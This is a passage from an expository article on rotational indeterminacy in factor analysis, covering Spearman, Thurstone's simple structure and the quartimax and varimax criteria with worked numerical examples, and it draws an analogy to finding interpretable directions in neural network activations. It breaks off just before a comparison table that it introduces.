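# Rotation indeterminacy in factor analysis and the search for real features in neural networks

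## The factor model and why its axes are not fixed

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many observed variables by a smaller number of hidden variables, called factors. Psychologists developed it for test scores. Charles Spearman started this work in 1904, when he noticed that schoolchildren's grades in different subjects all correlated with one another and proposed one hidden general ability behind them. Later psychologists allowed several factors, which created a problem that doesn't arise with a single factor. The factors span a space, and the correlations can determine that space without determining which directions in it should count as the factors. Statisticians call this rotational indeterminacy. Because of it, two analysts can fit the same scores equally well and name different abilities.

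Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar question. To understand what a network computes, they try to break its internal numbers into directions that a person can interpret, and they have to ask whether those directions are properties of the network or products of the method that found them. Psychologists have argued over their own version since the 1930s.

### The model

Start with a table of data that has one row for each person and one column for each test. Suppose that every test has mean zero and variance one across the persons; any table meets this condition after one shifts and rescales its columns, and the covariance of two tests is then simply their correlation. Write one person's p scores as a column of numbers, x. The factor model is

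x = Λf + ε

Here f holds the person's factor scores, which are their values on the m hidden factors, with m smaller than p. The matrix Λ has a row for each test and a column for each factor, and the entry in row i and column k, called a loading, is the weight of factor k in test i. The last term, ε, holds the part of each test score that the factors don't account for. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 on verbal ability and 0 on arithmetical ability, a person's vocabulary score is 0.8 times their verbal ability plus a remainder. Anderson and Rubin (1956) pointed out in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis* that the equation looks like a regression, except that nobody observes the variables on the right-hand side.

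The model assumes that each factor has mean zero and variance one, which only sets its unit of measurement. It also assumes that the factors are uncorrelated with one another, though oblique factors, discussed below, drop this assumption. The remainders are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other. Anderson and Rubin call the condition that the remainders are uncorrelated with each other crucial, because it means that any correlation between two tests must come from the factors. Finally, the model assumes that the contributions of the factors add up. In *The Vectors of Mind*, the address that set out the version with many factors, Thurstone (1934) granted that without this assumption the problem "seems well-nigh hopeless".

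The part of each test's variance that comes from the common factors is the test's communality, and the rest is its unique variance. Unique variance includes both chance error and any ability that only that test requires, and a single set of scores per person is not enough to separate the two.

Geometrically, each column of Λ is an arrow in a space with one dimension per test. The m arrows span a flat subspace called the factor space, which is a plane if there are two factors. Each person's test scores would lie exactly in this subspace if the remainders didn't scatter them around it. A person's factor scores are coordinates in the factor space, and the columns of Λ are the axes that define those coordinates.

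### What the correlations leave open

Nobody can see f, so an analyst has to work from the correlations between tests. The model implies a definite pattern for them. Write E for the average over the population and the superscript ᵀ for the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Then

E[xxᵀ] = E[(Λf + ε)(Λf + ε)ᵀ] = Λ E[ffᵀ] Λᵀ + Λ E[fεᵀ] + E[εfᵀ] Λᵀ + E[εεᵀ]

The two middle terms vanish, because the remainders do not correlate with the factors. E[ffᵀ] is the identity matrix I, because the factors have variance one and do not correlate. E[εεᵀ] is a diagonal matrix, Ψ, with the unique variances down its diagonal. What remains is

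Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Σ is the table of correlations between tests. To get the correlation of two different tests, multiply their loadings on each factor and add up the products. The factor scores have dropped out, and only the loadings and unique variances are left.

Now take any orthogonal matrix Q of size m by m, meaning one for which QQᵀ = I. Such matrices describe rotations, and also rotations combined with a mirror reflection. Replace Λ by ΛQ:

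(ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

Since QQᵀ = I, replacing the loadings Λ with ΛQ leaves Σ unchanged. If we also replace the factor scores f with Qᵀf, each person's test results stay exactly the same, because Λf = (ΛQ)(Qᵀf) and the remainder does not change. The new factors still have variance one and are still uncorrelated, so they satisfy every assumption the old ones did.

With one factor, Q can only be 1 or −1, so the analyst can only flip the factor's sign, which is harmless. With two factors there is one free angle, and with m factors there are m(m − 1)/2, or 45 for ten factors. Anderson and Rubin also prove the converse for orthogonal factors, that if two loading matrices of full rank give the same ΛΛᵀ, one must be a rotation or reflection of the other.

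A bigger sample would not remove the indeterminacy, because the derivation already uses the true correlations of the whole population. The likelihood, the usual measure for comparing statistical models, does not help either. Shalizi's textbook chapter *Factor Models* (2016) observes that if the factors follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the rotated factors follow exactly the same distribution, and the likelihood depends on the loadings only through ΛΛᵀ. With Gaussian factors, therefore, nothing in the data can favour one set of axes. If the factors are not Gaussian, the data may contain evidence for one set, because averages of third or fourth powers can differ between axes even when the correlations agree. To use that evidence, an analyst has to assume something about the true factors, for instance that they are statistically independent.

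The choice of axes is wider if the factors may correlate with one another, which is often realistic, since verbal and arithmetical ability may well go together. Such factors are called oblique because their axes need not meet at right angles. Let M be the matrix of correlations between factors, so that Σ = ΛMΛᵀ + Ψ, and let A be any invertible m by m matrix. Replacing Λ with ΛA and M with A⁻¹M(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves Σ unchanged, because the A's cancel. Requiring each factor to have variance one leaves m(m − 1) free numbers in A, twice as many as for uncorrelated factors.

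Statistical programs can print a single table of loadings only because they impose an extra condition. A common one requires the matrix ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ to be diagonal with its entries in descending order; another sets the top right-hand corner of Λ to zero. Anderson and Rubin describe such conditions as "more or less arbitrary ways of determining the factor loadings uniquely", with no psychological theory behind them. Thurstone's rule of simple structure, which prefers axes that leave many loadings near zero, was an attempt at a meaningful condition.

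### Four tests and two accounts of them

For example, two word tests and two number tests might have the loadings in the second and third columns below. Verbal ability drives scores on the word tests, and arithmetic ability drives scores on the number tests. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees, so that Q has rows (0.707, −0.707) and (0.707, 0.707), gives the loadings in the fourth and fifth columns.

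| Test | Verbal | Arithmetical | First rotated factor | Second rotated factor | Communality | Unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Reading | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Addition | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Number series | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The rotation leaves the correlations between the tests unchanged. Vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 on the original axes and at 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 on the rotated ones. Addition and number series give the same result. Vocabulary and addition share no factor on the original axes, so their correlation is 0, and on the rotated axes it is 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. The other three pairs of a word test and a number test also correlate at 0 on both sets of axes.

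The interpretation of the table has nonetheless changed. All four tests now load positively on the first factor, which a psychologist might call general ability. The second factor raises scores on number tests and lowers them on word tests. Someone who saw only these two columns might report that people differ in overall ability and, separately, in a leaning towards numbers over words, whereas the original columns would lead them to report two unrelated skills. The general factor has appeared even though no word test correlates with any number test.

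Rotation also changes how each person is described. A person one unit above average in verbal ability and one unit below in arithmetic has factor scores (1, −1). The rotated scores are (0, −1.41), which describe someone with average general ability and a strong leaning towards words. Both descriptions predict a vocabulary score of 0.8 before the remainder is added.

Oblique axes allow stranger results. If the first factor is still verbal ability, and the second is a blend of 0.6 parts verbal and 0.8 parts arithmetical ability, the two factors correlate 0.6. Addition then has loadings of −0.6 and 1.0, and number series has loadings of −0.45 and 0.75. The correlations between tests are unchanged, but a reader could now take the table to mean that verbal ability harms a person's arithmetic when the blended factor is held constant.

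In Thurstone's geometry, each test is an arrow whose coordinates are its loadings. When the axes are at right angles, the correlation of two tests is the scalar product of their arrows, which depends on the arrows' lengths and the angle between them. The arrows for vocabulary and reading point the same way, at right angles to those for addition and number series, so neither verbal test correlates with either number test. Rotating the axes together changes the loadings but not the arrows, so the correlations stay the same.

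The rotation preserves the model's fit, every reproduced correlation, and the communalities, which are the squared lengths of the arrows (for vocabulary, 0.8² on the old axes and 0.32 + 0.32 on the new). It also preserves the factor space, because the columns of ΛQ span the same plane as those of Λ. According to Shalizi's *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015), a set of notes he has since revised, observation can determine at most the distribution of the common part Λf and the unique variances. Observation therefore cannot determine individual loadings or which of them are zero. The factor scores change with the axes, and they remain indeterminate even after the analyst has chosen axes. The factors' names change too, since analysts name a factor by looking at which tests load on it.

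The data may fail to determine even quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, as in the four-test example. Loadings of 0.75 and 0.64 for vocabulary and reading would also produce a correlation of 0.48, but with different communalities and a different factor space. Anderson and Rubin prove that four tests are too few to determine the communalities in a two-factor model. They also prove that adding a third test for each ability, with a nonzero loading on it, is enough to determine both the communalities and the factor space. The 45-degree rotation would still be possible with six tests, just as it is with four.

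Rotation indeterminacy matters most when someone reads the loadings as causal effects. Shalizi gives an example with six observed variables and three factors, in which the first variable depends on only one factor, with a loading of 0.87. Read causally, this means that raising the factor by one standard deviation would raise the variable by 0.87 standard deviations, and that changing the other factors would not affect it. After he rotates two of the factors, the same variable has loadings of 0.13 and 0.86 on them. The rotated model fits equally well but implies different causal effects. Critics use the term reification for treating a factor as a thing that exists in the mind only because the model fits the data. Some set of axes might still be the causally correct one, but the correlations cannot identify it.

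Principal components analysis, which people often confuse with factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the observed variables with the largest variance, then the sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This ordering fixes the axes as long as the variances differ. In the four-test example, the two largest components tie at a variance of 1.48, so any rotation of the pair does equally well. Rao, in *Estimation and Tests of Significance in Factor Analysis*, distinguished the two methods by their statistical models. Components summarize the measured variables, without hidden causes or unique variances, whereas factors are separate variables that the measurements reflect imperfectly. The methods come close when all the unique variances are equal. Anderson and Rubin show that the best-fitting loadings are then proportional to the principal components.

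### The same table for a neural network

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers. The layers between the input and the output consist of hidden units, each of which computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. Recording every activation in one layer for many inputs produces a table with the same structure as the psychologist's, with inputs in place of persons and hidden units in place of tests. For a language model, a row might represent one word in the context of its sentence and contain several thousand activations.

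Each row is a point in a space with one dimension per hidden unit. A basis of this space is a set of axes such that every point can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The hidden units form one basis, just as the tests do in psychology. A researcher who suspects that the meaningful quantities lie along other directions, each spread over many units, can write the activations as Λf + ε and look for those directions as the columns of Λ.

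If the researcher requires only that the directions reproduce the correlations between units, with fewer directions than units, the algebra above applies without change and ΛQ does as well as Λ. Unlike test scores, a network's activations have no measurement error, and the researcher can collect as many rows of them as computing resources allow, but more rows do not determine the rotation. The researcher can also alter an activation and observe how the network responds, which gives information that a table of correlations does not contain.

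## 1904–1947: one general factor, several abilities, and simple structure

### One factor and the tetrad test

Spearman's model had a single factor, so there was nothing to rotate, but he had to show that one factor was enough. Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, ranked small groups of schoolchildren by their marks, by what teachers and classmates thought of their cleverness, and by how finely they could tell apart two tones, two shades or two weights. To correct for measurement error, which pushes correlations towards zero, he divided the average correlation between two kinds of ranking by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each kind. In a village school, the rankings of intelligence correlated 0.55 with one another, the rankings of sensory discrimination 0.25 with one another, and the two kinds 0.38 with each other. The corrected value, 0.38/√(0.55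 × 0.25), is about 1. Spearman concluded that the measures of intelligence and of the senses share a single common element. He then claimed that any two dissimilar intellectual activities correlate only because both depend on a "common fundamental Function", whose nature he left for later work.

The evidence for so broad a claim was thin. The same formula gave 1.04 in a second school, which no true correlation can reach, and Spearman averaged it with 0.96 from another formula to arrive at 1.00. But the second school, a preparatory school for boys, also gave him a table with a striking pattern:

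| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

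With one exception, no correlation is larger than its neighbour on the left. Spearman called this a hierarchy, and a single factor would produce it. If measure i has loading aᵢ on the factor and shares nothing else with the other measures, then measures i and j correlate at aᵢaⱼ, and each row of the table is a multiple of every other row. For any four measures it follows that

r₁₂r₃₄ − r₁₃r₂₄ = a₁a₂a₃a₄ − a₁a₃a₂a₄ = 0

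Spearman and his students later made this quantity, the tetrad difference, their standard test for a single factor. Four measures can be paired off in three ways, so the test compares three products. For classics, French, English and music, the products are 0.83 × 0.51 = 0.42, 0.78 × 0.57 = 0.44 and 0.63 × 0.67 = 0.42, which are nearly equal. For French, mathematics, pitch and music, they are 0.27, 0.33 and 0.26, but chance can easily produce a gap of that size because the school had only 33 boys and Spearman's main figures for pitch came from the 22 who took music lessons.

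The test needs at least four measures, because three positive correlations can nearly always be written as products of three loadings. *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (Thomson, 1951) has a section on this point, that any three tests define a "g", Spearman's letter for the general factor.

### Group factors and a model with many factors

Spearman found an exception in his own data. The corrected correlation between two Latin exercises and two French ones was 0.86 instead of 1, so each pair had something in common that the other pair lacked. He therefore limited his claim to dissimilar activities. Psychologists later used the term "group factor" for an ability that only some tests share.

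A small group factor can make the tetrad products unequal. Suppose four tests all load 0.7 on a general factor, and two of them also load 0.4 on a writing-speed factor. Those two correlate at 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65, and every other pair at 0.49. One tetrad product is then 0.65 × 0.49 = 0.32 while the other two are 0.24, so the single-factor model fails even though a strong general factor is present.

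Thurstone complained in his 1933 address that psychologists interpreted such failures to suit their own views. Those who hoped to prove the general factor blamed the tests for measuring more than one thing, and those who hoped to disprove it announced that it did not exist. He thought a failure showed only that the correlations needed more than one common factor, one of which might still be intelligence. He was also skeptical of the successes, since an investigator could get one by picking tests with only one thing in common or by discarding tests that did not fit. Someone could even assemble several batteries (sets of tests given to the same people), each with its own general factor, and then find that a mixture of tests from all of them needed more than one common factor.

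Thurstone's example was a set of twenty tests that William Brown had used to support Spearman. The psychologist Stephenson had computed all of the set's roughly 15,000 tetrad differences. Thurstone found that two factors accounted for the correlations and that the tests fell into a verbal group and a perceptual group. Brown had taken the perceptual group to represent Spearman's factor and attributed the remainder to verbal ability. Thurstone replied that it was just as logical to call the verbal group general and treat perception as the special ability.

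Thurstone introduced a model with several factors in *Multiple Factor Analysis* (1931). He wrote each correlation as a sum of products of loadings, written compactly as ΛΛᵀ. The smallest number of factors that reproduces the correlations exactly is the rank of the correlation table with the communalities on its diagonal. If the rank is one, every two-by-two determinant in the table is zero. These determinants are the tetrads, so Spearman's test became the special case of one factor.

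Thurstone's 1931 paper left out the unique variances, which made every test a point on the surface of a ball. The correlation of two tests is the cosine of the angle between their points. Thurstone recognized that the axes were still arbitrary, so he needed a rule for drawing them. His rule was to find the test with the largest total correlation with the others, collect all the tests that correlate positively with it, and run the first axis through the centre of gravity of that group. The second axis had to be at right angles to the first, in the plane containing the first axis and the centre of gravity of another group, and so on.

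These axes were easy to compute by hand, and Thurstone named the factors he got from them. From correlations among the interests typical of eighteen professions, he reported four factors, which he identified as interests in science, language, people and business. But the rule did not make the axes meaningful, and adding a few tests to a battery would shift the centre of gravity and change the loadings.

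### Simple structure

In the 1933 address Thurstone tried to avoid the problem by looking at clusters, groups of tests that lie close together on the ball. Clusters stay the same under rotation. Nine tests from W. P. Alexander in Glasgow, for instance, fell into a verbal cluster and a cluster of performance tests such as mazes and picture puzzles. But Thurstone admitted that a battery can need several factors and contain no clusters. In *The Vectors of Mind*, his 1935 book of the same title, he proposed simple structure instead.

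Real test scores from the 1920s illustrate his aim. Truman Kelley tested 140 seventh-grade children on the speed and power of their reading and arithmetic. Harold Hotelling analysed the correlations by principal components in 1933, and Deakin (2012), in *History of Mathematics*, recalculated Hotelling's figures. The second and third columns below give the two largest components, and the last two columns give the same components after a 45-degree rotation.

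| Test | First component | Second component | First rotated | Second rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading speed | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| Reading power | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Arithmetic speed | 0.61 | −0.67 | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| Arithmetic power | 0.58 | −0.66 | −0.05 | 0.87 |

Hotelling interpreted the first component as general ability and the second as the difference between arithmetical and verbal ability. Yet the four correlations between reading and arithmetic tests were only 0.26, 0.08, −0.06 and 0.09. Rotating the two components gives a reading factor and an arithmetic factor, and half of the loadings become small.

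Thurstone wanted a rule that would pick such axes in general. Suzuki, in *因子分析の単純構造(長文)*, a message to a Japanese mailing list, quotes three conditions from the 1935 book. By 1947, in *Multiple-Factor Analysis*, Thurstone had five. For a table of loadings with m factors they amount to this:

1. Every test has at least one zero loading.
2. Every factor has at least m zero loadings.
3. For every pair of factors, several tests have a zero loading on one and a nonzero loading on the other.
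4. If there are four or more factors, a large proportion of the tests have zero loadings on both factors of any pair.
5. For every pair of factors, only a few tests have nonzero loadings on both.

The number m in the second condition matters because, if oblique axes are allowed, an analyst can choose any m − 1 tests and draw the axes so that all of them have zero loadings on a given factor, just as one can always pass a plane through the origin and two given points. These zeros are not evidence of anything. If further tests lie in the same plane, the analyst has found something that the choice of axes did not guarantee. Thurstone accordingly described the 1935 conditions as ways to overdetermine the axes. With real scores the loadings are never exactly zero, so somebody has to decide whether a value such as the 0.26 for reading speed is close enough. For two decades analysts decided by eye,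 from plots of one factor against another, and formulas for simplicity did not appear until 1953.

Thurstone expected the right axes to give many zero loadings because a person has many abilities and a particular task should call on only some of them. Sharp eyesight, for example, does not help anyone tell two tones apart. If he was right, the true table of loadings contains many zeros, and axes drawn anywhere else will obscure them. The argument is plausible for a varied battery of tests, but it assumes that Spearman was wrong. Spearman believed that one ability enters every intellectual task, and he had found it even in the discrimination of tones. A factor that enters every test has no zeros in its column, so it fails the second condition.

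Thurstone also expected the axes to stay the same when the battery of tests changed. Gorsuch, in *Basic Factor Models*, calls the choice of simple structure mathematically arbitrary, and reports that Thurstone hoped a test would keep the same loadings in any analysis that contained the same common factors. Adding tests on one side of a centre of gravity moves it, but a plane through many tests stays where it is as long as the new tests draw on the same abilities and some of them also lie in the plane. The encyclopedia article *Factor Analysis* (2004) describes this advantage over components: in Thurstone's theory, different sets of variables can depend on the same factors.

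The same wish for stability led Thurstone to oblique axes. In Alexander's data, the angle between the verbal and performance clusters was less than 90 degrees, and Thurstone expected all mental abilities to correlate positively. The size of these correlations also depends on who takes the tests. *Second-Order Factors* (Thurstone, 1944) compares abilities to height and weight, which remain the same two measurements even though their correlation varies with how a group is selected. An analyst who insisted on right angles would have to redraw the axes for each group and would lose the zero loadings.

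### Seven primary abilities

Thurstone tested the method on a large scale in *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938). He gave 56 tests to 240 volunteers, most of them university students. He extracted the factors from the correlations by the centre-of-gravity method and rotated them towards simple structure, keeping them at right angles. He named seven factors: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualization, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. Deakin observes that the list includes no general ability.

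Spearman analysed the same correlations and objected in 1939. Almost all of them were positive, and he found a dominant general factor with some smaller group factors. He argued that Thurstone had not disproved the general factor, because the rotation had only divided it among the seven abilities. Spearman was right that rotation does not change the correlations, but for the same reason he could not use them to show that his own axes were the true ones. The two men were describing the same factor space in different coordinates, and they disagreed about whether an ability common to every test is a cause or an average of several causes.

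### The box problem

Nobody knows the true abilities behind a set of test scores, so Thurstone tried his method on objects whose true dimensions he knew. He introduced the example in 1940, and the version in his 1947 book has twenty boxes and twenty variables. Each variable is computed from a box's length x, width y and height z. The variables include squares such as x², logarithms, exponentials, the areas of the faces such as xy, the diagonals of the faces and their perimeters such as 2x + 2y. The boxes stand in for people and the variables for tests, and the analysis makes no use of what the variables mean.

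The correlations required three factors. The unrotated factors, extracted by the centre-of-gravity method, matched none of the three dimensions. This is expected, because an axis through the middle of all the measurements reflects a box's overall size. After rotation to simple structure, the three factors were recognizably length, width and height, even though the factor model assumes that every measurement is a weighted sum of the dimensions, and x², log x and the exponential of x are not.

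Still, the boxes were a favourable test case, because eighteen of the twenty variables omit at least one dimension. Only the volume and the diagonal through the box use all three. Thurstone's assumption that a test draws on some abilities and not on others was therefore true of the boxes by construction, so the example cannot show that it is true of minds. Later psychologists extended the exercise to other known objects and to random numbers.

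### The general factor returns

If the primary factors are allowed to correlate, an analyst can factor the table of their correlations too. A factor found this way is called a second-order factor. In 1941 Louis and Thelma Thurstone reported a new study of Chicago eighth-graders, using sixty tests and oblique axes, in which one second-order factor accounted for most of the correlation among the primary abilities. Louis Thurstone wrote in 1944 that second-order factors offered a way to reconcile his theory with Spearman's.

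The account explains why Spearman's test had so often succeeded. If five primary abilities correlate only because each depends partly on a general factor G, then four tests that share no primary ability are connected only through G, and their tetrad differences vanish. Spearman picked tests that were as different as possible, so he chose the batteries in which a second-order factor looks like a single common factor. If a battery includes two tests of the same primary ability, the tetrad differences no longer all vanish.

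Thurstone worked through an example with 32 trapezoids, each determined by four lengths: half the base, the height, and the two parts into which the height line divides the top. He took sixteen measurements of each figure, such as areas, sides and ratios, most of which depend on two or three of the lengths and none on all four. Factor analysis with oblique rotation recovered the four lengths. The lengths had correlations of 0.32 to 0.53 with one another because he had made some figures larger than others. One second-order factor, which he interpreted as size, reproduced these correlations almost exactly, with loadings of 0.71 and 0.70 for the two parts of the top, 0.73 for half the base and 0.45 for the height. For example, the loadings imply a correlation of 0.71 × 0.70 = 0.50 between the two parts of the top, against 0.48 in the data.

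He chose four lengths because the three dimensions of a box were too few to test whether a single size factor existed. One factor can nearly always explain three correlations. This is Thomson's point about any three tests, applied to factors.

Adding the size factor, G, does not improve the fit to the measurements. A test's loading on G is a weighted sum of its loadings on the primaries, so G lies in the factor space that the primaries already span. Some psychologists preferred to split each primary into its share of G and a remainder uncorrelated with G. The first part of the top, for example, is 0.71 G plus 0.70 times a remainder a. This gives five uncorrelated factors, although four are enough to fit the measurements.

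Thurstone was cautious about interpreting second-order factors. The primaries may correlate because they have something real in common, or merely because of how the investigator selected the people. If he had drawn the four lengths of each trapezoid independently at random, there would have been no size factor, whereas redrawing every figure at two or three times its area would have produced a strong one. The four primaries would have been the same in both cases. He proposed distinguishing the two explanations by checking whether the single second-order factor reappears in groups selected in different ways. The choice of tests also matters. If the battery contains pure measures of a general ability, that ability can appear among the primaries instead of as a second-order factor.

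### Reyburn and Taylor's criticism

The most direct attack on simple structure came from Reyburn and Taylor in Cape Town. In *On the Interpretation of Common Factors* (1943), they argued that the rule lacked objectivity and did not deliver the stability Thurstone hoped for, because loadings changed with the battery and a person's scores on the primary abilities changed with the tests. They also argued that simple structure at best gives back the factors the tester put in, since a suitable choice of tests can make any set of factors show simple structure.

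Among the four tests of the previous section, vocabulary and addition show simple structure on the verbal and arithmetical axes. A different battery might contain only tests that require words and numbers equally, such as arithmetic story problems, and tests that score a person's lead in numbers over words. Each of these tests has two nonzero loadings on the verbal and arithmetical axes, but only one on the axes for general ability and for leaning toward numbers or words, so Thurstone's rule selects the latter axes. The people are the same in both cases, and only the tester's idea of what makes a natural test has changed.

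Reyburn and Taylor recommended that the investigator state a hypothesis before placing the axes. The investigator draws the first axis through a cluster of tests expected to share a factor. They then remove that factor from all the tests by projecting them onto the space at right angles to it, and draw the next axis through what remains of a second cluster. This makes the investigator's assumptions visible, but it cannot show that they are correct.

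Thurstone did not mention Reyburn and Taylor in his paper of the following year, though parts of it bear on their charge. He granted that some factors are incidental. For example, an unusually skilled examiner who gave part of the battery to part of the group could create a factor unrelated to the content of the tests. He thought a factor deserved confidence when an investigator could build new tests, predict how they would load, and confirm the prediction in new groups. Such confirmation helps rule out incidental factors, but it does less to answer Reyburn and Taylor, since a psychologist who believed in general ability and a leaning towards numbers could also build new tests and predict their loadings correctly.

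To choose between the two, psychologists need evidence from outside the table of correlations. In 1933 Thurstone named two kinds: whether training in one ability carries over to another, and whether abilities are inherited separately. He expected that isolating mental abilities would be a problem in genetics. Years later he and the geneticist Herluf Strandskov tested for separate inheritance by comparing identical with fraternal twins on the seven abilities and on seven controls that Strandskov had made up on the spot. Deakin, who heard Strandskov lecture in 1963, remembers him reporting that only spatial visualization showed significant heritability, and that the two ranked next were both controls. The second part of the study, which was to cover the twins' scores on 59 tests, never appeared, so the result is known only from what one student remembered almost half a century after the lecture.

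## 1953–2026: rotation criteria from quartimax to sparse losses

Until the 1950s, analysts looked for simple structure by eye and recomputed the loadings by hand after every turn of the axes, so a single rotation could take weeks or months. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, notes that analysts could also use what they already knew about the tests to judge each turn. Two analysts with different expectations could therefore reach different axes from the same correlations. When electronic computers arrived, psychologists replaced visual judgement with a rotation criterion, a formula that scores how simple a table of loadings is, and used the computer to search for the axes with the best score.

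Thurstone had published such a formula in 1935. For each test, he multiplied together the squared loadings on all the factors, then summed the products over the tests. A test's product is zero if the test has at least one zero loading, which is his first condition for simple structure. But his procedure for minimizing the sum did not work. Also, once one of a test's loadings is zero, the others can take any values without changing the sum. The first formulas that analysts could use in practice came in 1953 and 1954.

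### Carroll's criterion and quartimax

Write λᵢₖ for the loading of test i on factor k, with p tests and m factors, and let ∑ mean "add up over". The criterion that John Carroll proposed in 1953 is

∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ ∑ₖ λᵢⱼ² λᵢₖ², leaving out the terms with j = k

This criterion multiplies each test's squared loadings on two different factors, then sums the products over all tests and pairs of factors, counting each pair twice. A product is zero if either loading is zero, so the sum reaches its minimum of zero when every test loads on at most one factor. The analyst looks for the axes that minimize the sum.

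The criterion is zero on the verbal and arithmetical axes of the four-test example. When the axes are turned by 45 degrees, vocabulary has a squared loading of 0.32 on both axes and contributes 2 × 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.205. Reading contributes 0.065, and the two number tests contribute the same two amounts, for a total of 0.539.

Quartimax, which several other authors reached independently and by different reasoning, asks for the axes that make the sum of the fourth powers of the loadings largest:

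∑ᵢ ∑ₖ λᵢₖ⁴

As long as the axes stay at right angles, this picks the same axes as Carroll's criterion. For any test,

(∑ₖ λᵢₖ²)² = ∑ₖ λᵢₖ⁴ + ∑ⱼ ∑ₖ λᵢⱼ² λᵢₖ² (j ≠ k)

The left-hand side is the square of the test's communality, which an orthogonal rotation cannot change. A rotation that increases the sum of the fourth powers therefore reduces Carroll's sum by the same amount. In the four-test example, the fourth powers sum to 1.078 on the simple axes and 0.539 on the rotated ones, and adding Carroll's sum gives 1.078 in both cases.

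Quartimax gives a test a higher score the more unevenly its communality is divided among the factors. A test with a communality of 0.64 scores 0.41 if one factor accounts for all of it and 0.20 if two factors share it equally. The score doesn't depend on which factor a test loads on, so a table in which every test loads on the same factor and no other also gets the best possible score.

### Kaiser's varimax

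Henry Kaiser's varimax (1958) looks down the columns instead of along the rows. It asks for the axes that make this quantity largest:

∑ₖ [ (1/p) ∑ᵢ λᵢₖ⁴ − ( (1/p) ∑ᵢ λᵢₖ² )² ]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings in column k. It is large when a factor has strong loadings on some tests and loadings near zero on the rest, which makes the factor easy to name. The variance is zero when all tests load equally on a factor, so that factor adds nothing to the criterion.

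In the four-test example, the squared loadings on the verbal factor are 0.64, 0.36, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their variance is 0.072. The arithmetical factor has the same mean and variance, so the score is 0.145. After the 45-degree turn, the squared loadings in each column are 0.32, 0.18, 0.32 and 0.18. These are closer together, so the score drops to 0.010.

These are "raw" varimax scores. Kaiser noticed that tests with low communality have small loadings and so hardly affect the result. He recommended dividing each test's loadings by the square root of its communality before the rotation and multiplying them back afterwards, so that every test counts equally. He hoped this would make the axes more stable from one battery to the next, since a test's communality depends on the other tests in the battery. With normalized loadings, the four-test example scores 0.5 on the simple axes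 and 0 on the turned ones. Browne warns that in small samples the adjustment gives extra influence to tests whose loadings are least reliable.

### Turning two factors at a time

Kaiser's algorithm never turns all the axes together. It takes two factors, finds the best angle for that pair, and moves on to the next pair. The best angle has an exact formula. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the loadings of test i on the two factors, and define

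uᵢ = xᵢ² − yᵢ² and vᵢ = 2xᵢyᵢ

Turning the pair by an angle φ changes the loadings to xᵢ cos φ + yᵢ sin φ and −xᵢ sin φ + yᵢ cos φ. The sum of their squares stays the same, and the difference of their squares becomes uᵢ cos 2φ + vᵢ sin 2φ. The varimax score of the two columns is half the variance of the sum plus half the variance of the difference, so only the difference matters. Its variance is largest when

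tan 4φ = 2 cov(u, v) / (var(u) − var(v))

where the variances and the covariance run over the tests. Within each full turn of 4φ, two values satisfy this equation. They lie half a turn apart, and one gives the highest score and the other the lowest. At the highest, cos 4φ has the same sign as var(u) − var(v).

The whole procedure, which Weide and Beauducel (2019), in *Varimax Rotation Based on Gradient Projection Is a Feasible Alternative to SPSS*, describe as the one in conventional statistical software, then runs as follows:

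1. Normalize the loadings, if Kaiser's adjustment is wanted.
2. Take the first two factors, compute φ, and replace both columns with the turned ones.
3. Do the same for every other pair, always using the latest loadings.
4. Compute the varimax score of the whole table. If it has risen noticeably since the last round, go back to step 2.
5. Undo the normalization.

Turning one pair leaves the other columns alone, so no step can lower the total score.

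In the turned columns of the four-test example, the two loadings of each test have the same size. Every u is therefore 0, while the v's are −0.64, −0.36, 0.64 and 0.36. Var(u) and the covariance are 0, and var(v) is 0.27. So tan 4φ is 0, cos 4φ must be negative, and φ is 45 degrees. The new columns are (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6, 0, 0). These are the arithmetical and verbal factors with their order swapped and the verbal factor's sign reversed, which is as close to the original table as any criterion can come.

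Newer programs often use gradient projection, which moves the axes in small steps that improve the score and works for almost any smooth criterion. It can stop in the wrong place. In the example, the varimax score is lowest at the 45-degree axes, but its slope there is zero, so a program that started there and only followed the slope would not move. Weide and Beauducel recommend normalizing the loadings, allowing at least 250 steps, and keeping the best result from at least ten random starting positions.

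### What a criterion assumes about abilities

Quartimax and varimax agree on the four tests because no word test correlates with any number test. Real abilities mostly correlate, and when they do, the two criteria can disagree completely. Suppose tests of the same kind correlate at 0.53, tests of different kinds correlate at 0.45, and each test has a communality of 0.53. The table gives the loadings that three criteria select. Quartimin is Carroll's criterion applied to oblique axes.

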